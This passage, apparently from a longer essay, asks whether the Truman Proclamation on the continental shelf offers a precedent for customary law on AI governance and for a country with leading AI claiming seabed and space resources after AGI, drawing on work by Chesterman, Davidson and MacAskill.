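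Two extra cases are too few to say how often new technology produces new custom, but they suggest looking at whether the conduct is public and whether other states expect to benefit from it. Governments announce AI laws and export controls but keep much of their military and intelligence use of AI secret. For the secret uses, the cyber case is the closer guide. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, prefers the comparison with space and has called AI "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". Chesterman, who quotes this, thinks she exaggerates. He is probably right, since existing law covers most of what AI does.

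### Is anyone's conduct becoming law?

No state's conduct on AI in 2025 or 2026 clearly meets the standard for new customary law that the International Court of Justice set in 1969. Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. Emrys Schoemaker, of the Graduate Institute in Geneva, describes the American, Chinese and UN-led models of AI governance as competitors, which makes uniform practice even less likely.

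After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments on several continents set up AI safety institutes. But they did so as a matter of policy and did not suggest that the law required it. Within two years, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs.

Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons looks more like the 1945 case, in that one state has acted openly on a new capability and many governments have tolerated it. But Chesterman attributes their tolerance to sympathy for Ukraine's cause, so they may well object when a different army uses the same weapons. Such leniency can also be used to justify later actions by other states. Chesterman gives the example of NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, which some lawyers defended as "illegal but legitimate". Russia later cited their arguments to justify annexing Crimea and invading Ukraine. Truman's government had a milder version of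 this experience when Chile and Peru cited the shelf doctrine to support claims to 200 miles of sea.

Governments have also tried to put common expectations in writing. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The United States and Britain declined. The statement lists general priorities, such as safe, open and trustworthy AI, and creates no binding duties. It records what governments hope for, but customary international law also requires evidence that they act that way and accept the practice as law. The case for a custom is weaker still because the United States, which has leading AI companies, refused to sign.

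A promise of safe AI could still lead to law after a weak beginning, since Truman's proclamation was also a short policy statement, with only one government behind it. The more serious difference is that governments have less reason to follow the AI promise. A government that copied Truman gained a stretch of seabed and gave up almost nothing, while one that acts on a promise of safe AI has to accept limits on its own AI industry, and a government that does nothing can still benefit from the caution of others. The rules on the continental shelf and satellite overflight became law quickly, but they gave states permission to act, whereas much of what people want from international law on AI is restraint. Chesterman sees growing support for one such restraint, on the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Each nuclear power has an obvious interest in its rivals' caution in this area, so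 this restraint has a better chance of spreading than a general promise of safety.

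## Could a country use the precedent to claim unowned resources after AGI?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers how the country with the best AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can.) One way is to take resources that nobody owns. Davidson's main example is solar energy, though he also mentions the high seas and patents. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured the rest could raise its output up to a billionfold if it had enough raw materials.

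Davidson is unsure whether this would make a leading country more dominant or only preserve its existing lead. Suppose the leader produces 60 per cent of world output when the race into space begins. If every country takes resources in proportion to its economy, the leader gets 60 per cent of the solar system and remains one and a half times as large as everyone else combined. To get more than 90 per cent, it would need an advantage from going first, which self-copying machines could provide. If each side's mining robots double in number every year, a leader that starts with one and a half times as many, and launches about two years and seven months before the others, will have nine times as many for as long as the doubling lasts. But other countries could see this coming and would have good reason to prevent it, unless the leader could credibly promise to respect their sovereignty.

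Even if countries took resources only in proportion to their economic output, the effects could be large and lasting. A technological lead tends to fade as other countries catch up, but a country that took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it briefly had 90 per cent of world output would still hold them after its lead had gone.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the same group, fears that the rule in space will be "seizers keepers". Both he and Davidson think that an early claim to unowned resources could last, and the continental shelf is a large modern example of one that did. Neither names the Truman Proclamation in the main text of his essay.

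### MacAskill's proposals

MacAskill would like governments to delay large-scale use of space resources, or at least agree on rules before it starts. They could ban the ownership of certain types or quantities of resources, or require many countries to approve a claim before anyone acts on it. These limits could take effect only when needed, for instance once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. He also thinks small additions to new laws could matter later, such as a clause making any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. He expects little resistance to such a clause today, because officials think rapid expansion into space is very unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

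He pays special attention to the United States, whose decisions could set precedents for other countries. The history of the continental shelf supports this view, since Nixon could not narrow the rule that Truman had started.

MacAskill's case for temporary rules is less convincing. He points to Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and he thinks the delay helped persuade other countries to join an American-led project. But by the time a temporary limit on space claims came up for renewal, the leading country might be far stronger than when it signed. If the limit lapsed by default, that country could end it by refusing to renew it. A rule that stayed in force until governments agreed on a replacement would protect other countries better.

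### The international seabed

Nobody had claimed the outer continental shelf before 1945, and no general treaty dealt with it. The deep seabed and outer space, by contrast, are unclaimed because treaties forbid states to claim them. UNCLOS calls the seabed beyond all national shelves the Area and declares it the common heritage of mankind. According to a note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* (2025), this means that no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, and nobody may acquire rights to its minerals except under the treaty. The International Seabed Authority controls mining there and must share the proceeds equitably. It has issued 31 exploration contracts but has no rules for commercial mining. In July 2026 its council again failed to finish them, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator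 delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 as a stopgap until a treaty came into force. Under the Act, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license Americans to explore and mine, but the United States disclaims any sovereignty, exclusive rights or ownership over the deep seabed. Britain, France, West Germany and Japan passed similar laws in the early 1980s and coordinated with the United States to avoid overlapping licences. All four joined UNCLOS after a 1994 agreement softened its mining rules. The United States has not joined, but it has issued no new licence since 1984.

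In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 Act. The order does not mention international law or the Authority. An American Society of International Law essay in *ASIL Insights* (2025) traces the order to the arrangements of the 1980s and notes that the passages on international waters seem to have followed lobbying by The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Within days of the order, the firm's American subsidiary applied to explore and mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. Potato-sized lumps of metal ore, called nodules, cover much of the seabed there. The area the subsidiary wants to explore holds an estimated 15.5 million tonnes of nickel.

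The company had no permit by early December 2026. NOAA received a revised application in March and later certified the exploration part of it, a step that comes before a licence. Conservation groups sued in September over the certification, as the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) reported in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*. In November the company said it expected NOAA's decision by mid-December (*The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, Marine Technology News, 2026).

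Other governments have mostly opposed the American plan. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that no state may mine the Area outside UNCLOS, even if it never joined the treaty. The European Commission agreed with her, and China called the American move a violation of international law. IISD's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reported that 46 countries wanted a moratorium or pause on deep-sea mining and that the Authority's members had unanimously reaffirmed its exclusive mandate. The United States replied that it had not approved any application. An October analysis, The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, found no other country known to accept such applications on its own authority, and no commercial seabed mining anywhere.

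The United States can argue that the UNCLOS mining rules do not bind it. It has never accepted them as customary law, and custom generally does not bind a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. In July 2026 Carvalho's office proposed asking an international tribunal whether the ban on claiming the Area had become customary law, but the Authority's members could not agree to ask. Most of their doubts concerned timing, procedure and wording, so the failure to agree is weak evidence of how they would answer the question. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that customary duties to prevent pollution and assess environmental impact bind the United States in any case.

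But an exemption for one country is much less than Truman achieved. He needed other states to accept a new right, and they went on to claim the same right themselves. On the deep seabed, other states have protested and so far have not done the same.

An American permit would also be worth less to its holder than a lease on the shelf, because it would exclude other Americans but not a foreign company with a contract from the Authority for the same nodules. According to The Maritime Executive, companies applying to the United States are already seeking areas that the Authority has contracted to others. A mining company that has to pay for ships and equipment wants secure title as much as the oil companies did in the 1940s. The Metals Company has kept a second option through another subsidiary, which holds an exploration contract from the Authority that the council extended in July.

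By contrast, the seabed in US federal waters already belongs to the United States. In November 2026 the administration awarded exploration leases there after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Environmentalists promised to fight the deal, but the United States did not need any other government to recognise its right to lease the area.

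### The Moon and beyond

The United States, China and Russia are among the more than 110 parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II forbids any state to appropriate outer space or a celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means.

The treaty does not specify who owns material that someone removes. In the United States, the Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 lets citizens own, use and sell the space resources they obtain. The act also disclaims any American sovereignty or exclusive rights over a celestial body, in nearly the same words as the 1980 seabed law. Luxembourg passed a comparable law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

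The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, likewise state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also provide for temporary "safety zones", in which countries coordinate to avoid interfering with each other's work. More than fifty countries had signed by August 2025, but China and Russia had not.

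That month Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting head, told reporters that the United States wanted to be first to reach the best part of the Moon, where there is ice and sunlight, and to claim it for America. Taken literally, that is what Article II forbids. But Duffy made the remark offhand while promoting plans for a lunar reactor, whereas two departments spent more than a year preparing Truman's proclamation. A more realistic concern is that a country could put a reactor or mine on a scarce site and use a safety zone to keep others away, controlling the site without claiming to own it.

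### Four differences from 1945

| | Continental shelf in 1945 | Deep seabed today | Space today |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the resource close to the claimant's territory?** | Yes, it adjoins the coast | No, it lies beyond every national shelf | No, not in any useful sense |
| **Do others gain the same right?** | Yes, every coastal state gets its own shelf | They could issue licences too, but the first to mine takes the nodules | They can extract too, but the first to arrive takes the best sites |
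| **Does a treaty forbid the claim?** | No | Yes, though the United States never joined it | Yes for territory, and the United States has joined; states dispute how it applies to extraction |
| **How many states can use the resource?** | Few could drill, but any coastal state could sell licences | Few, and none mines commercially | Five have made soft landings on the Moon |

In 1945, closeness to the coast made the claim sound natural and also divided the resource, because each country's coast adjoins a different piece of seabed. Closeness does not divide resources this way in space. In 1976 a group of equatorial countries claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory. A satellite in this orbit stays over one spot on the ground. The countries used an argument much like Truman's, but those with satellites rejected it and the claim never became law. Without closeness as a test,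 the simplest remaining rule is first come, first served, which favours whoever has the best rockets and robots.

Truman's claim met little resistance largely because governments that might have objected could make the same claim themselves. Even a coastal state with no drilling industry could lease its shelf. But a government without a space programme gains almost nothing from an equal right to mine asteroids, because it has no asteroid of its own to lease, though it could host a mining company, as Luxembourg hopes to do.

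The treaties also make protest easier, because a government that objects can now cite a text. But a state can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice. Leaving might not free it from the ban on appropriation, which many lawyers regard as customary law too, but that depends on other countries being willing and able to insist on the ban. A year may also be too little time for them to respond if AI is transforming the leading country's economy within months.

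### Owning what is extracted

The best case for using the 1945 precedent is that the 2015 law claims little. Congress claimed no territory on the Moon, only ownership of what Americans extract, just as Truman made no claim to the water above the shelf. Three countries have since passed similar laws, and dozens have endorsed the principle through the Accords. The Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of lunar rock and soil, which the United States has treated as its own without serious objection. On this view, a custom allowing extraction is already forming, much as the shelf doctrine did in the late 1940s.

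This is a good argument for small-scale mining, but it doesn't support a claim like Truman's, which covered all the oil before anyone had extracted it. Under the 2015 law, an American company that digs up a tonne of ice owns that tonne, but it has no right to the ice still in the crater and cannot exclude a Chinese company from it. This is closer to the rule for fish on the high seas, which belong to whoever catches them, than to the continental shelf. State practice supporting this rule is also limited. Only four countries have such laws, and the Accords are political commitments. China and Russia, two of the three countries that have brought back lunar samples, have not signed the Accords.

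Davidson's scenario needs more than a right to extract resources, because a country would have to fill a large share of the useful orbits with solar collectors and keep them there. At that scale, using space differs little in practice from appropriating it. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty prohibits appropriation by use as well as by formal claim, so accepting the sale of lunar ice does not commit governments to accepting the occupation of these orbits.

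Other countries may find it harder to object later, because a right to take whatever a country can extract grows with technology, as the 1958 limit on the continental shelf did. MacAskill therefore wants norms for small-scale uses that would still be acceptable if those uses grew much larger, and he notes that it is unclear which private uses the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Governments could easily settle some of this now, for example by capping how much material or orbital space one country may take without wider consent.

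### What if the leader does not need acceptance?

This assumes that the country making the claim cares whether others accept it. Truman's government cared, for the sake of American drillers, ships and fishing crews. A country that had AGI, robot factories and most of the world's output might not need foreign investors or access to foreign waters. It could sell the resources at home or use them itself, and other countries might be unable to stop it.

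This objection is serious, and the Truman Proclamation does not resolve it. The episode shows how a strong country that still needed others won their agreement, but it is not evidence about a country that could act without that agreement. If such a country took the asteroids, it would not be relying on the precedent. Other governments might call the seizure unlawful, and they might be right, but their protests alone would not recover the resources.

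The objection is weaker for the period before the leader becomes that strong, which is when a claim would have to begin. A country with 60 per cent of world output faces rivals with the other 40 per cent, and some of them probably have nuclear weapons and the means to attack satellites. Launching a large mining fleet would take time, and other countries would see it happening. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, so his economic argument does not show that they would let it proceed. The leader would also depend on foreign suppliers. MacAskill notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip supply chain, which would give them bargaining power early on.

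At that stage a country might well want other countries to agree to its claim, and it could offer them something in return. The closest equivalent to Truman's offer would be to reserve a share of orbits or asteroids for every country, including those that could not yet reach them, and let each lease out its share. With a billion times Earth's sunlight available, even a small share could be worth more than a country's entire economy today. MacAskill similarly argues, about AGI itself, that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it.

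Other governments would have the most influence over the leader while it still needed chips, trade and peace. But the resources would still seem remote then, and seeking a generous division of them might not seem worth much effort. By the time everyone could see what the resources were worth, the leader might no longer need to offer anything. It could also break an earlier promise to share them. Other countries would be safer with some control of their own over the launch sites, factories or chips that the expansion required.
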